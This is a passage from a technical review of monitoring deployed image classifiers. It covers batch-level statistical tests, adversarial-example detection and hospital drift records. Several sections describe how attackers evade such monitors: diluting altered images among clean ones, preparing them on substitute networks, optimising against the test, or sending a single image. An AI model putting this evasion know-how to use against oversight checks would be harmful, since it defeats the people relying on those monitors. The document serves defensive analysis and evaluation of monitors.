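Li and colleagues link each query to the most similar earlier ones and examine the shape of the resulting graph. An attacker typically sends many variations of one image, moves to a better starting point and repeats the process, which gives the graph a tree-like structure. Ordinary queries are more scattered. Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.04% in streams with a lot of unrelated traffic.

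The absence of a trail does not rule out an attack. As Lee and colleagues explain, an attacker can train a substitute classifier, find adversarial examples for it and use them against the real one. An attacker who has a copy of the marketplace's classifier needs no trial queries either. In both cases, the altered weapon photograph could be the only image the marketplace receives from the attacker.

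### Accounts and equipment records

After a batch-level alarm, the operator can also count how many accounts sent the most unusual images. If four of the window's 700 accounts sent the 50 most unusual images, a popular new phone is an unlikely explanation, because it should affect many sellers. The experiments with query histories show that the similarity of images within one account can reveal an attack. Using the number of accounts to explain a batch alarm extrapolates from those experiments.

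The operator should compare the count with the usual distribution, because a few large sellers may send most photographs in any week. A shop that rephotographs all its stock under new lights can also produce a concentrated but harmless change. Conversely, attackers may use many accounts. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can switch accounts with almost no difficulty, which is plausible for a free website but less so for a hospital system with a few authorised users.

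Equipment records can support a natural explanation for an alarm. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) lists the site, device, vendor and scanning protocol among the details that can reveal a mismatch between development and deployment data. If an alarm starts on the day a hospital installs a new scanner, the scanner is an obvious candidate cause. The list suggests what to check but gives no measured detection rate. Timing alone can also mislead, because attackers may happen to start in the same week or may wait for a product launch to provide cover.

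The marketplace could run a stronger check by testing this week's photographs from older phones against reference photographs from the same models. If the alarm disappears, the new phone probably explains it. If the alarm persists, something else has changed as well. The check requires enough photographs from each model and reliable records of which phone took them, but a seller can edit the camera details stored in an image file. A hospital that records which scanner it used has less reason to worry about forgery. Roschewitz and colleagues also warn that such records reveal only changes in the attributes that someone collected.

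### Using several signals together

A signal is most useful if it rarely appears without an attack. In the earlier hypothetical year, 9 of the 101 alarms came from attacks and 92 from natural shifts or chance. If near-duplicate queries accompany 60% of the attacks and 2% of the other alarms, about 5.4 of the alarms with this signal would be attacks and 1.8 would not, so the share of attacks rises from 9% to about 75%. If near-duplicates instead accompany 10% of the other alarms, perhaps because many sellers upload almost identical product photographs, the share is only about 37%.

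An operator can combine signals in this way, but should not count the same evidence twice. VD and PCD both use the classifier's features, so one grainy camera could raise both. An account record comes from outside the image, so it is more likely to add new information.

| Signal | Pattern that suggests an attack | Pattern that suggests a natural change | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread (VD) | Much larger difference than in known benign shifts | Difference similar to known benign shifts | A new class mix can also change the spread |
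| Local stability (PCD) | Noise changes the features more than usual | Features are about as stable as before | Noisy or ambiguous photographs; attacks that end far from a boundary |
| Detector trained on attacks and noise | Many images classed as attacked | Many images classed as noisy | A new camera may resemble neither group |
| Outputs compared with general features | Alarm from outputs only | Alarm from features only | Prevalence shifts also affect mainly outputs; the contrast is unreliable in small windows |
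| Adjustment for prevalence | Features differ more after the adjustment | Features match after the adjustment, as in a prevalence shift | A camera that favours one class; windows too small to show the difference |
| Labels for unusual images | Clear images misclassified in a direction that benefits someone | Few mistakes, or mistakes in many directions | A camera can make one class look like another; a larger natural change can hide an attack |
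| Near-duplicate queries | Long series of similar images with outputs that depend on earlier ones | No such series, or similar images with unrelated outputs | Scenes that change gradually; attacks prepared on another classifier |
| Number of accounts | Unusual images come from a few accounts | Unusual images come from many accounts | A large seller with new equipment; an attacker with many accounts |
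| Equipment records | Alarm persists when comparing images from the same device | Alarm starts with new equipment and disappears in that comparison | Forged or missing records; a second natural change |

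## Experiments with diluted attacks and informed attackers

In most of the experiments so far, every image in an attacked window was adversarial, and the attacker ignored the monitor. Both conditions make detection easier. Other people also upload photographs to the marketplace, so a real window will be mostly clean even if dishonest sellers make no effort to hide. An attacker who learns about the monitor also has a reason to try to evade it. Many of the single-image detectors that Tramèr examined failed when other researchers re-evaluated them, so good first results for a batch test deserve similar caution.

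Most evidence on diluted attacks and informed attackers comes from the people who designed the tests. They had little incentive to look for the most damaging attack, so their results are better read as upper limits on protection than as typical values.

### Windows that are mostly clean

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues applied their test to mixtures of adversarial and clean inputs. It missed more attacks as the clean share rose and as the sample shrank. It also lost power when they combined several attacks and one of them was hard to detect. They said they added a second detector, which judges inputs one at a time, mainly because the test was weak against a few adversarial examples among many clean inputs.

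*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (2022) reports a similar limit for density and coverage, which measure how well one set of points fills the neighbourhoods of another. Against the fast gradient sign method, these measures began to cross their thresholds only when more than about 25% of the batch was adversarial.

Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They filled windows of 50 CIFAR-10 images with different shares of clean images and of images altered with PGD at ε = 4/255. These are the shares of windows that each test flagged at α = 0.05:

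| Test | All adversarial | 40% clean | 60% clean | 80% clean | All clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| MMDAgg | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.548 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.806 | 0.274 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| PCD (local stability) | 0.996 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| VD (feature spread) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
| USAD (VD and PCD) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |

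USAD detected every window made up of ten adversarial images. With 40 clean images added to each window, making it 80% clean, USAD missed 65% of the windows. The MMD tests did worse, flagging these diluted windows little more often than clean ones.

When 80% of the images in a window were clean, VD alone detected more than twice as many windows as USAD did, although USAD includes VD. At that dilution PCD adds almost nothing but noise, and USAD sets its weights using clean images, so they don't reflect which of its two statistics a particular attack will affect. Adding MMD as a third statistic also lowered the power, from 0.769 to 0.611 against a weak attack (ε = 1/255) on every image in the window. Operators therefore should not assume that a combined test is at least as powerful as its best component.

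In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the adversarial fraction smaller and the windows larger. They used a stronger perturbation, ε = 8/255, and kept the reference set at 100 images. USAD flagged these shares of windows:

| Adversarial fraction | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
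| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| 1% | none altered | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.067 |

Larger windows help USAD a great deal when 10% of the images are adversarial. At 5%, USAD still misses about three in five attacked windows even with 1,000 images per window, and at 1% its detection rate is barely above its false-alarm rate. With 1,000 images, 10% of them adversarial, the best of the four MMD tests reached a detection rate of 0.578, while the other three stayed near 0.05.

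Differences of a few hundredths in the bottom rows mean little. Zhou and colleagues describe 500 tests for each entry, which would make every entry a multiple of 0.002. Entries such as 0.839 and 0.961 are not, so some must come from a different number of tests, possibly a smaller one.

The top two rows agree well with the 1/η² rule. A window of 50 images with 100 reference images has an effective sample size of 33, so a 5% fraction would need an effective size of about 133 to reach the same power of 0.650. This is impossible with 100 reference images, and the measured power stays well below 0.650.

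Under the same rule, an operator would need 400 reference images and windows of 4,000 to detect a 5% fraction as reliably as USAD detected a 10% fraction in windows of 1,000. A 1% fraction would require 10,000 reference images and windows of 100,000. These are rough extrapolations, which assume that the adversarial images differ from clean ones as much as they did in this experiment.

A correct alarm on a diluted window also flags many clean images. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *DDAD* that a system that discards flagged batches loses these images. If 10% of the images in a batch are altered, the system discards nine clean photographs for every altered one.

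### Attackers who take the monitor into account

Some attackers don't have access to the classifier and have to prepare their images on another network. Zhou and colleagues tested this case with three substitute networks and five attacks at ε = 4/255. USAD, using the features of the original ResNet-18, detected every window of 50 adversarial images. SAMMD was less reliable, and its power against AutoAttack fell from 0.995 to 0.387 when the images were prepared on one of the substitutes.

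Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD against an informed attacker, who made images to both fool the classifier and evade the monitor. SAMMD still detected these images, and only 61.34% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% of those from the ordinary attack. Gao and colleagues concluded that attacking the test makes adversarial images less effective against the classifier.

Another of their results makes this conclusion doubtful. Images made only to fool the monitor also fooled the classifier 89.08% of the time, more often than images made to fool both. Adding the classifier as a target should not make an attack less effective against it, so the figure of 61.34% may reflect a poorly tuned attack more than a real conflict between the two aims.

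Gao and colleagues also argue that SAMMD has an advantage because it tunes its kernel on part of each new window, so an attacker can't know the final settings in advance. They therefore attacked a version with fixed settings. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how well the test would do against an attacker who prepared for a range of likely settings.

Zhou and colleagues measured how informed attackers affect small windows. They attacked each statistic separately, at ε = 4/255, and again every image in the window was adversarial:

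| Statistic | Attacker | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 40 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | Ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VD | Informed | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
| PCD | Ordinary | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| PCD | Informed | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| USAD | Ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
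| USAD | Informed | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Against informed attackers, VD goes from the best single statistic to the worst. PCD loses much less, and USAD recovers fully at 30 images. This reverses the ranking on diluted windows, where VD alone beat USAD. Choosing VD because it handles dilution well therefore means losing most of the protection against informed attackers, while choosing USAD means lower power against small fractions of attacked images. Running both tests, each at a stricter α, might be a reasonable compromise, but the experiments did not test this.

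### A stronger attack and a per-image detector

USAD's recovery at 30 images depends on how strong the attack is. Zhou and colleagues also tested an informed version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses far more computation on each image and keeps the changes small. USAD detected only 44.8% of windows of 50 adversarial images from this attack, and PCD detected 41.5%. USAD had detected every window of that size from the simpler informed attack.

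The small perturbations may explain part of the drop. Their average ℓ2 size was 0.072, while the smallest budget in the paper's other tests with that norm was 48/255, or about 0.19. This test therefore differs from the others in both perturbation size and the attacker's knowledge, and a single result can't separate the two effects. The distinction makes little difference to an operator, since a real attacker can choose both.

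Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of attack against the detector from *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024), which judges images individually. It detected none of the adversarial images. The paper had reported AUROCs of 0.9931 and 0.9944 on a subset of ImageNet against two attacks not used in training. The attacker in that evaluation had access to the classifier but did not know about the detector. The two evaluations also used different datasets and measures, so their results are not directly comparable, but the near-perfect scores against uninformed attackers clearly did not carry over to Zhou and colleagues' attack.

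USAD does better in this comparison, but its advantage is smaller than the figures of 44.8% and 0% suggest. USAD uses 50 images for each decision, while the other detector uses one. If its errors were independent, a per-image detector that caught 2% of adversarial images would flag at least one image in about 64% of windows of 50 adversarial images. It would also flag some clean windows, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same false-alarm rate per window. Comparing by window would not help a detector that catches no adversarial images, but it could help one that catches a few.

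### Whether evading the monitor weakens the attack

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect batch tests to withstand informed attackers. For a classifier with two classes, they prove that

error on A ≤ error on P + d(P, A)

where d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean distribution P and the adversarial distribution A give to any set of images. If an attacker makes d small to avoid detection, the error on adversarial images must fall too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why batch tests do well against informed attackers in practice.

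The inequality is correct, but the monitor computes a quantity other than d from a few dozen images, and that quantity can be small while d is large. Zhou and colleagues say they test detection on adversarial images that have fooled the classifier. If those include the images from their informed attack, VD missed more than 80% of ten-image windows in which the classifier misclassified every image.

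An attacker whose altered images succeed less often may become easier to detect, because they must send more of them. If only 61% succeed, 100 successes take about 164 attempts, which raises the fraction of adversarial images. This helps detection only if the failed images reach the monitor, and the attacker may gain more by making each image less conspicuous than they lose by sending more.

### Whether larger windows restore detection

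Grosse and colleagues held that even an attacker who knows about the test cannot mislead it if the sample is large enough, but added that the necessary sample might be impractically large. Zhou and colleagues were more confident. They concluded from their informed attacks that evasion can work against small batches, but that the test consistently separates adversarial from clean images when batches are larger.

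Their results support this as long as the adversarial fraction stays the same. Against informed attackers, VD rises from 0.186 to 0.614 as the window grows from 10 to 50 images, but every image in these windows is adversarial, so the larger window contains five times as many altered images. An attacker does not have to send more altered images when the operator chooses a larger window.

When the number of altered images stays the same instead, detection in the experiment at ε = 8/255 gets worse in larger windows, as the dilution formula predicts. With ten altered images, USAD's power is 0.839 in a window of 100, 0.319 in a window of 200, 0.094 in a window of 500 and 0.067 in a window of 1,000. With five, it is 0.650 in a window of 50 and 0.061 in a window of 500.

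Larger windows therefore restore detection against an attacker whose images make up a steady share of the traffic, but not against one who sends a fixed number of images. Smaller windows help against a short burst, but they give the test less data and create more opportunities for false alarms. They also don't help much if the altered images arrive far apart, because each window then contains only one or two.

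The published experiments also test dilution and informed attackers separately. Zhou and colleagues' informed attackers fill the whole window with adversarial images, while their diluted attacks aren't designed to evade the monitor. In theory the two difficulties should compound, because dilution multiplies the difference between clean and adversarial images by η, and an informed attacker has already made that difference smaller. If each halves the difference, the monitor needs 16 times the effective sample size for the same power. Until someone measures the combination, an operator can't assume that USAD's 1.000 at 30 images or 0.961 at a 10% fraction would hold against an attacker who does both.

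### Attacks that need many successes and attacks that need one

How much these limits matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to ruin the marketplace's classifier has to cause errors on a noticeable share of photographs. If 1% of the images are adversarial, overall accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. The argument of Zhang and colleagues applies to this attacker, because diluting the attack enough to hide it also limits the damage to average accuracy.

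A seller with one gun to sell needs only one altered photograph, and the monitor is almost useless against it. In the experiment at ε = 8/255, USAD flagged 5.0% of the 50-image windows that contained one altered image (a 2% adversarial fraction), the same as the permitted false-alarm rate. The attack would not count as a harmful shift either, because average accuracy barely changes, even though that one listing could have serious consequences. A hospital would have the same problem with a single scan altered to support a fraudulent insurance claim.

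Many attacks lie between these extremes. A shop might want to list 500 guns among 50,000 photographs. Windows of 1,000 would contain an average of ten altered photographs each, which USAD would rarely detect. A single test on all 50,000 would be more likely to detect them. In the earlier Kolmogorov-Smirnov example, with a very large reference set, the number of altered images needed for a roughly even chance of an alarm was about 2.2 times the square root of the window size, or about 490 here. The number that can go undetected grows much more slowly than the traffic, so a long-term test limits how fast a persistent attacker can work. However, the operator would learn of the attack only after most of the guns had been listed.

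Repeated alarms can also reveal an attack that a test on a single window often misses. If USAD detects 44.8% of fully adversarial windows and the results are independent, five such windows in a row would produce at least one alarm about 95% of the time. Five clean windows would do so about 23% of the time, so the operator should count the alarms rather than only check whether there was one.

An attacker who needs only one misclassified image may still have to send many trial queries first, which gives the batch test more altered images to detect. If the attacker prepares the image without querying the deployed classifier, the test has only one altered image to detect.

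## What records from deployed image classifiers show

COVID-19 caused a natural shift in hospital X-rays in the spring of 2020. Two research teams have since replayed the images from that period to see how monitors would have responded, and other hospitals have reported on monitors they run every week. The results show what natural changes look like outside simulations, but they contain very little information about attacks.

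### Two hospital systems during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest radiographs of 78,542 adults, taken from January 2016 to December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network, that detected 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers tuned it on 10,000 images from the first half of 2016. Doctors were not using it, so nobody acted on the drift alarms.

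The researchers compared four ways of watching it:

- tracking the classifier's AUROC, here for telling X-rays with a finding from those without it, averaged over the findings
- an MMD test on 512 image features from an autoencoder
- an MMD test on the classifier's 14 outputs, which is a form of BBSD
- an MMD test on the features and outputs together

During the first wave of COVID-19, hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent on the X-rays, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. Both changes were obvious to radiologists. The combined test detected the start of the wave and also its end, though with a delay, while the average AUROC hardly changed.

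The test could detect the end of the wave because its reference set moved forward in time. It compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. When the wave ended, the test was comparing new patients with those from the wave. A moving reference set gradually comes to include any lasting change, harmless or not, and the test then stops detecting it.

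The pandemic was probably an easy change to detect. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues raised the share of men in the window. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05, but only when they had replaced 40% of the images in the window with images of men. A large hospital can take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months.

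The combined test was also more sensitive to increases in some patient groups than in others. In a window of 4,000 images, replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18–35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but the threshold was 30% for patients over 65 and for inpatients. Part of this difference comes from how common each group already was. Only 6% of the patients were aged 18–35, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to 10.7%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so the 30% replacement raised their share only to 73.4%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because extra inpatients (57% of patients) were easier to detect than extra outpatients (19%), which Kore and colleagues could not explain.

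They had also kept only images from the ten most common X-ray devices, about 98% of the total, so this dataset can't show how the monitors would react to a rare new device.

The classifier may have been affected even though its AUROC held steady. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings moved more. Tracking every finding separately is more sensitive but noisy, and it gives staff a lot to watch.

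Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tracked individual findings in 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, dated July 2019 to June 2021, using a classifier for nine findings. Their score, MMC+, measures how much the latest 30 days of images differ from those of October to December 2019. It combines distances for the classifier's outputs, general image features and the information stored with each image, such as the scanning position.

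All three distances rose together in mid-March 2020, and the score never returned to its old level. The score took time to reach the alarm threshold because the 30-day windows at first contained mostly images from before the change. Merkow and colleagues count 27 daily windows without an alarm after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March, so the first alarm presumably came in early April.

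The table shows how often the AUROC for a finding stayed within its normal range, which the researchers set at three standard deviations either side of its average in the reference period:

| Finding | Windows without an alarm | Windows with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Edema | 84.5% | 81.0% |
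| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

Performance can leave the normal range because it has improved. The classifier got better at recognising lung opacity, though worse at recognising enlarged hearts. For pneumothorax, the AUROC had varied so much in 2019 that almost any value counted as normal.

Merkow and colleagues conclude that performance is consistent while the score stays below its threshold. Their figures only partly support this, because the AUROC for cardiomegaly was outside its normal range in 29% of windows without an alarm. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of windows, because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days and nearly all the windows with an alarm belong to one long event.

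An increase in chest X-rays in which the beam passes through the patient from front to back likely caused the decline in cardiomegaly detection. The heart looks larger in these images, and their share rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. The scanning position is stored with each image, so an operator could have noticed this change without labelling anything.

### When monitors disagree

A test can correctly detect a change in the images even when the classifier's outputs have not changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated three properties of a shift. It is detectable if a test can find it, task-relevant if it changes the classifier's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance. They used public datasets rather than records of live use, but their study helps explain why alarms did not correspond to changes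 in accuracy in the two hospital systems.

Two published DenseNet-121 classifiers, each trained on a different collection of chest X-rays, were run on a third collection, ChestMNIST. For each classifier, one MMD test used 64 principal components of the penultimate-layer features and another used the outputs for five findings. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones.

The first experiment changed the features without changing the outputs. The last layer of the network computes its outputs z from the features h as

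z = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed after training. If an experimenter adds a change δ for which Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, and the outputs stay the same. These classifiers have 1,024 features, and 1,013 independent directions of change leave all of their outputs alone. Badea and colleagues added such changes at three strengths to both classifiers. The feature test detected all six and the output test detected none, and both were correct.

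They then altered the images themselves with ten kinds of change, such as blur, rotation and brightness, at three strengths each. Across both classifiers, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. For a typical change, about 87% of the squared movement in the features was in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

To measure harm, the researchers mainly used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels. They checked how well each signal predicted the harm from a kind of change that they had left out when fitting the prediction:

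| Signal | Average error in predicting Brier harm | Error for AUROC loss, relative to guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average harm | 0.0148 | 1.00 |
| Shift in the average predicted probability | 0.0068 | 1.63 |
| MMD on features | 0.0164 | 0.57 |

The shift in average probability predicted Brier harm best but predicted AUROC loss worse than guessing. MMD on features did the opposite. Only the Brier comparison was planned as a formal test, so the AUROC results are weaker evidence, but they are still a good reason not to call any one signal a "harm detector".

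When only the feature test raises an alarm, Badea and colleagues recommend checking the equipment, image processing and origin of the images. They would not withdraw or recalibrate the classifier without support from its outputs, later labels or a predefined rule. They also advise against counting the monitors' alarms as votes, because the monitors measure different things. Roschewitz and colleagues' procedure for identifying shifts also depends on the difference between features and outputs.

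None of the 30 changes was an attack, but another experiment gives some idea of what one might look like. The researchers calculated the smallest change in the features that would move the outputs by a set amount. An attacker also wants a small change with a large effect on the answer. On the original two classifiers, the feature test detected five of the six changes and the output test detected three. On two further networks, the feature test missed all six changes, while the output test detected the four larger ones, so relying on features alone seems risky.

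The study has other limitations. The classifiers' average AUROCs on ChestMNIST were 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 the researchers had set beforehand. The image changes were also artificial, and a real change of hospital or scanner might affect features and outputs in different proportions.

Each classifier has 18 outputs, but seven of them are practically constant and can never reveal a shift. An operator who applies a Bonferroni correction for all 18 would test each output at 0.05/18 instead of 0.05/11 and lose statistical power without any benefit.

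### Monitors in daily use

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has 17 of its own AI programs in clinical use, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images rather than classify them, but they face many of the same equipment changes as classifiers. *State of the AI*, a paper by the clinic's staff (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), describes their weekly checks of run counts, failures, scanner settings and patient characteristics. The staff use control charts, which flag values outside the usual limits, along with Kolmogorov-Smirnov and chi-squared tests.

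Two of the programs stopped receiving images. In one case, the description of a scan had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the computer systems caused the problem. A batch test on images can't raise an alarm when no images arrive to fill the window, but a weekly count of runs revealed both problems.

In a third case, which took longer to explain, a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each failure looked different to the staff who reported it. At the annual review in 2024, a chi-squared test showed that the failures were concentrated on a new type of CT scanner. Further checks traced them to the large images and thin slices that the scanner often produced, rather than to the scanner itself. The specialists' median turnaround time was 44 minutes without the program's outline and 19 minutes with it.

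Cook and colleagues also describe an unexpected rise in the use of one program's results. A single new user had been clicking on the wrong results because the screen was confusing. An operator looking for attackers might have found this suspicious because the activity came from one account.

In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) studied Aidoc's commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull, which had flagged 13,569 of 332,809 head scans from 37 American radiology practices. The odds of a false positive were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, and nearly four times as high when the image contained artifacts. Radiologists reviewed only 200 cases to establish the correct answers, so these ratios are imprecise.

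A batch-level test could easily miss a classifier that keeps making more mistakes on one manufacturer's scans. If the share of Philips scanners stays the same from month to month, the distribution of images does too, and the test has no shift to detect.

Rohren and colleagues used a language model to read the radiologists' reports so that people didn't have to label thousands of scans. It recognised reports of bleeding almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. But *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine language-model agents to read reports on 29,766 head scans, and its best AUROC was only 0.78. The two figures are not directly comparable because the data and reference answers differed, but an operator should test the language model before trusting its labels.

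The reports can be wrong too. In 3.5% of the discordant cases, the detector had found real bleeding that the radiologist had missed, according to Carey's trade-press account of the same study, *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*.

Disagreements between a classifier and radiology reports can serve as a monitor. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, an abstract on Aidoc's website, describes this approach for a detector of blood clots in the lungs. The detector disagreed with a language model's reading of the reports on 373 of 11,999 scans (3.1%). The monitor raised an alarm if the rate of disagreement exceeded its 95% confidence interval for seven days in a row. A 2–3% fall in the detector's specificity doubled or tripled the disagreements, which the monitor could detect within about three weeks. Aidoc sells detectors of this kind, so independent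 confirmation would help.

Live monitors can produce many alerts. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a radiotherapy system that compares automatic outlines of organs with the clinicians' versions. In six months, the system recorded 93 outliers, 16 shifts in trend and one gradual drift. These were all events to investigate, but an outlier is not necessarily an error.

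Another monitor for brain-bleed detectors checks scans one at a time. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to detect bleeding and counted how many agreed with a commercial detector. They tested the method on 2,919 previously collected scans, not in live use. The commercial detector was wrong in 138 of the 1,617 scans (8.5%) where all five networks agreed with it, and in 454 of the 1,302 scans (35%) where at least one disagreed.

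Disagreement between networks is a useful warning, but networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Agreement might be even less useful for ruling out an attack, because an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Fang and colleagues did not test this.

### What the records can reveal about attacks

The monitoring that Kore and colleagues and Cook and colleagues describe includes no check for altered pixels, so the hospitals would most likely have recorded an altered scan as an ordinary error. For example, if someone altered a scan so that the detector flagged bleeding where the radiologist saw none, the hospital would record a false positive, just as it would for an image artifact. The absence of attacks from these hospital records is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

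People have more obvious reasons to manipulate images elsewhere, and they may not need to compute a perturbation to do it. A seller can cover part of a gun with a sticker to get the banned product past content moderation, a fraudster can hold up a printed photograph to pass a face check, and the maker of a phishing page can crop or blur a copied bank logo to stop software from recognising it.

Crude changes, such as stickers and blurred logos, are more likely than small perturbations to be recorded as attacks. A marketplace moderator who finds a gun half hidden under a sticker can guess why the sticker is there. A gun photograph with a perturbation of 4/255 looks like any other gun photograph, so the moderator would probably report that the classifier had made a mistake. To recognise the attack, someone would need the original photograph or have to test how the classifier responds to slightly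 changed copies. If a collection of incidents contains only stickers and blurred logos, attackers may prefer simple methods, or nobody may have recognised the other attacks.

It is also hard to confirm that a batch monitor has caught an attack. Someone has to find the altered images and show that they contributed to the alarm. If investigators stop at the first plausible explanation, such as a new phone released that week, they record the attack as a natural shift.

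An attack becomes public only if someone notices the wrong answer, realises that someone caused it deliberately and publishes the case. Companies have reasons not to publish, since describing a successful attack is embarrassing and can help the next attacker. Hospitals also leave many problems unreported. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that adverse events involving medical devices are typically underreported.

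If each attack independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a public report, 500 attacks would produce no reports with a probability of 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that a site had not been attacked hundreds of times.

Even a long list of incidents would not give the rate of attacks without the total number of photographs. The marketplace could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of photographs for manipulation. If it found no attacks in a sample of 3,000, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With a million photographs a year, that still allows for up to 1,000 attacks, not counting any that the check can't recognise.

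Asking practitioners how often they face attacks has the same problem, since they can report only the attacks they have noticed. Many may have no monitor. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study about monitoring in general, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) also states that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring.

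### How the record of natural shifts is biased

Natural shifts also go unpublished. Merkow and colleagues write that real, labelled examples are rare and that hospitals seldom share them, which is one reason they studied the pandemic. Kore and colleagues studied it too. Both teams knew in advance roughly when the images had changed, and the change was large. Their results therefore probably overstate how well monitors detect smaller, unpublished changes, such as a software update on one scanner.

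Missing labels also leave it unclear which of the recorded changes did harm. Both teams extracted their labels automatically from radiology reports. If the pandemic changed how radiologists wrote those reports, label errors could account for some of the apparent changes in accuracy and hide some real ones.

Labelling a sample by hand can also mislead if the sample no longer matches the hospital's mix of patients. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month to match its usual mix. The classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the measured error rate is 9.2%. If the mix reverses and 90% of patients are women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the hospital still measures 9.2% because it goes on checking 90 men and 10 women. With an alarm from a batch-level test, the hospital would have known to change the sample.

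The records of natural shifts and of attacks are not comparable. Large natural shifts leave traces in patient numbers, equipment and scanning positions, which a hospital can study years later. A successful attack leaves a wrong answer on an image that looks normal. Counting the published cases would therefore overstate how dominant natural causes are, by an unknown amount.

Hidden attacks are not necessarily common. Few people can send images to a hospital's classifier, and most of them have nothing to gain by fooling it. The marketplace is more exposed because anyone can open an account and some sellers profit from the classifier's mistakes. To estimate how likely an alarm is to mean an attack, an operator has to start from who has access to the classifier and who has a motive to fool it, because no published rate can replace this local information.

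## Setting alarm thresholds for tests that run repeatedly

A significance level of α = 0.05 suits a test that is run once. A test run every hour would raise about 438 false alarms (5% of 8,760 tests) in a year in which nothing changed, and a daily test would raise about 18. These averages hold even if successive results are dependent, because the expected number of alarms is the sum of the individual probabilities. Staff who get more than one false alarm a day will probably stop investigating alarms, and so miss the real ones.

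### Average time between false alarms

It is more practical to choose the average number of tests between false alarms, which quality engineers call the average run length and some software calls the expected run time. If every test has the same probability α of a false alarm, this average is 1/α. An hourly test at α = 0.05 therefore raises a false alarm every 20 hours on average. To average one a year, the operator needs α = 1/8,760, or about 0.0001.

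The wait for a false alarm varies widely around its average. The probability of no false alarm in the first t tests is (1 − α)^t. A monitor set to average one false alarm a year raises none in about 37% of years, but has an 8% chance of raising one in the first month. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the same distribution for an average wait of 200 tests. Half of the waits are 138 tests or shorter, and a tenth are 21 or shorter. An early false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is wrong.

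A stricter α reduces power only modestly. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, c(α) = √(½ · ln(2/α)), and the effective sample size needed to detect a given gap grows with c(α)². For the marketplace's ten softmax outputs, moving from α = 0.05 to α = 1/8,760 raises c from 1.73 to 2.46. The operator needs about twice the effective sample size to detect the same gap, but gets one false alarm a year instead of 438. A permutation test also needs more computation at the stricter α, with at least 8,759 shuffles instead of 19.

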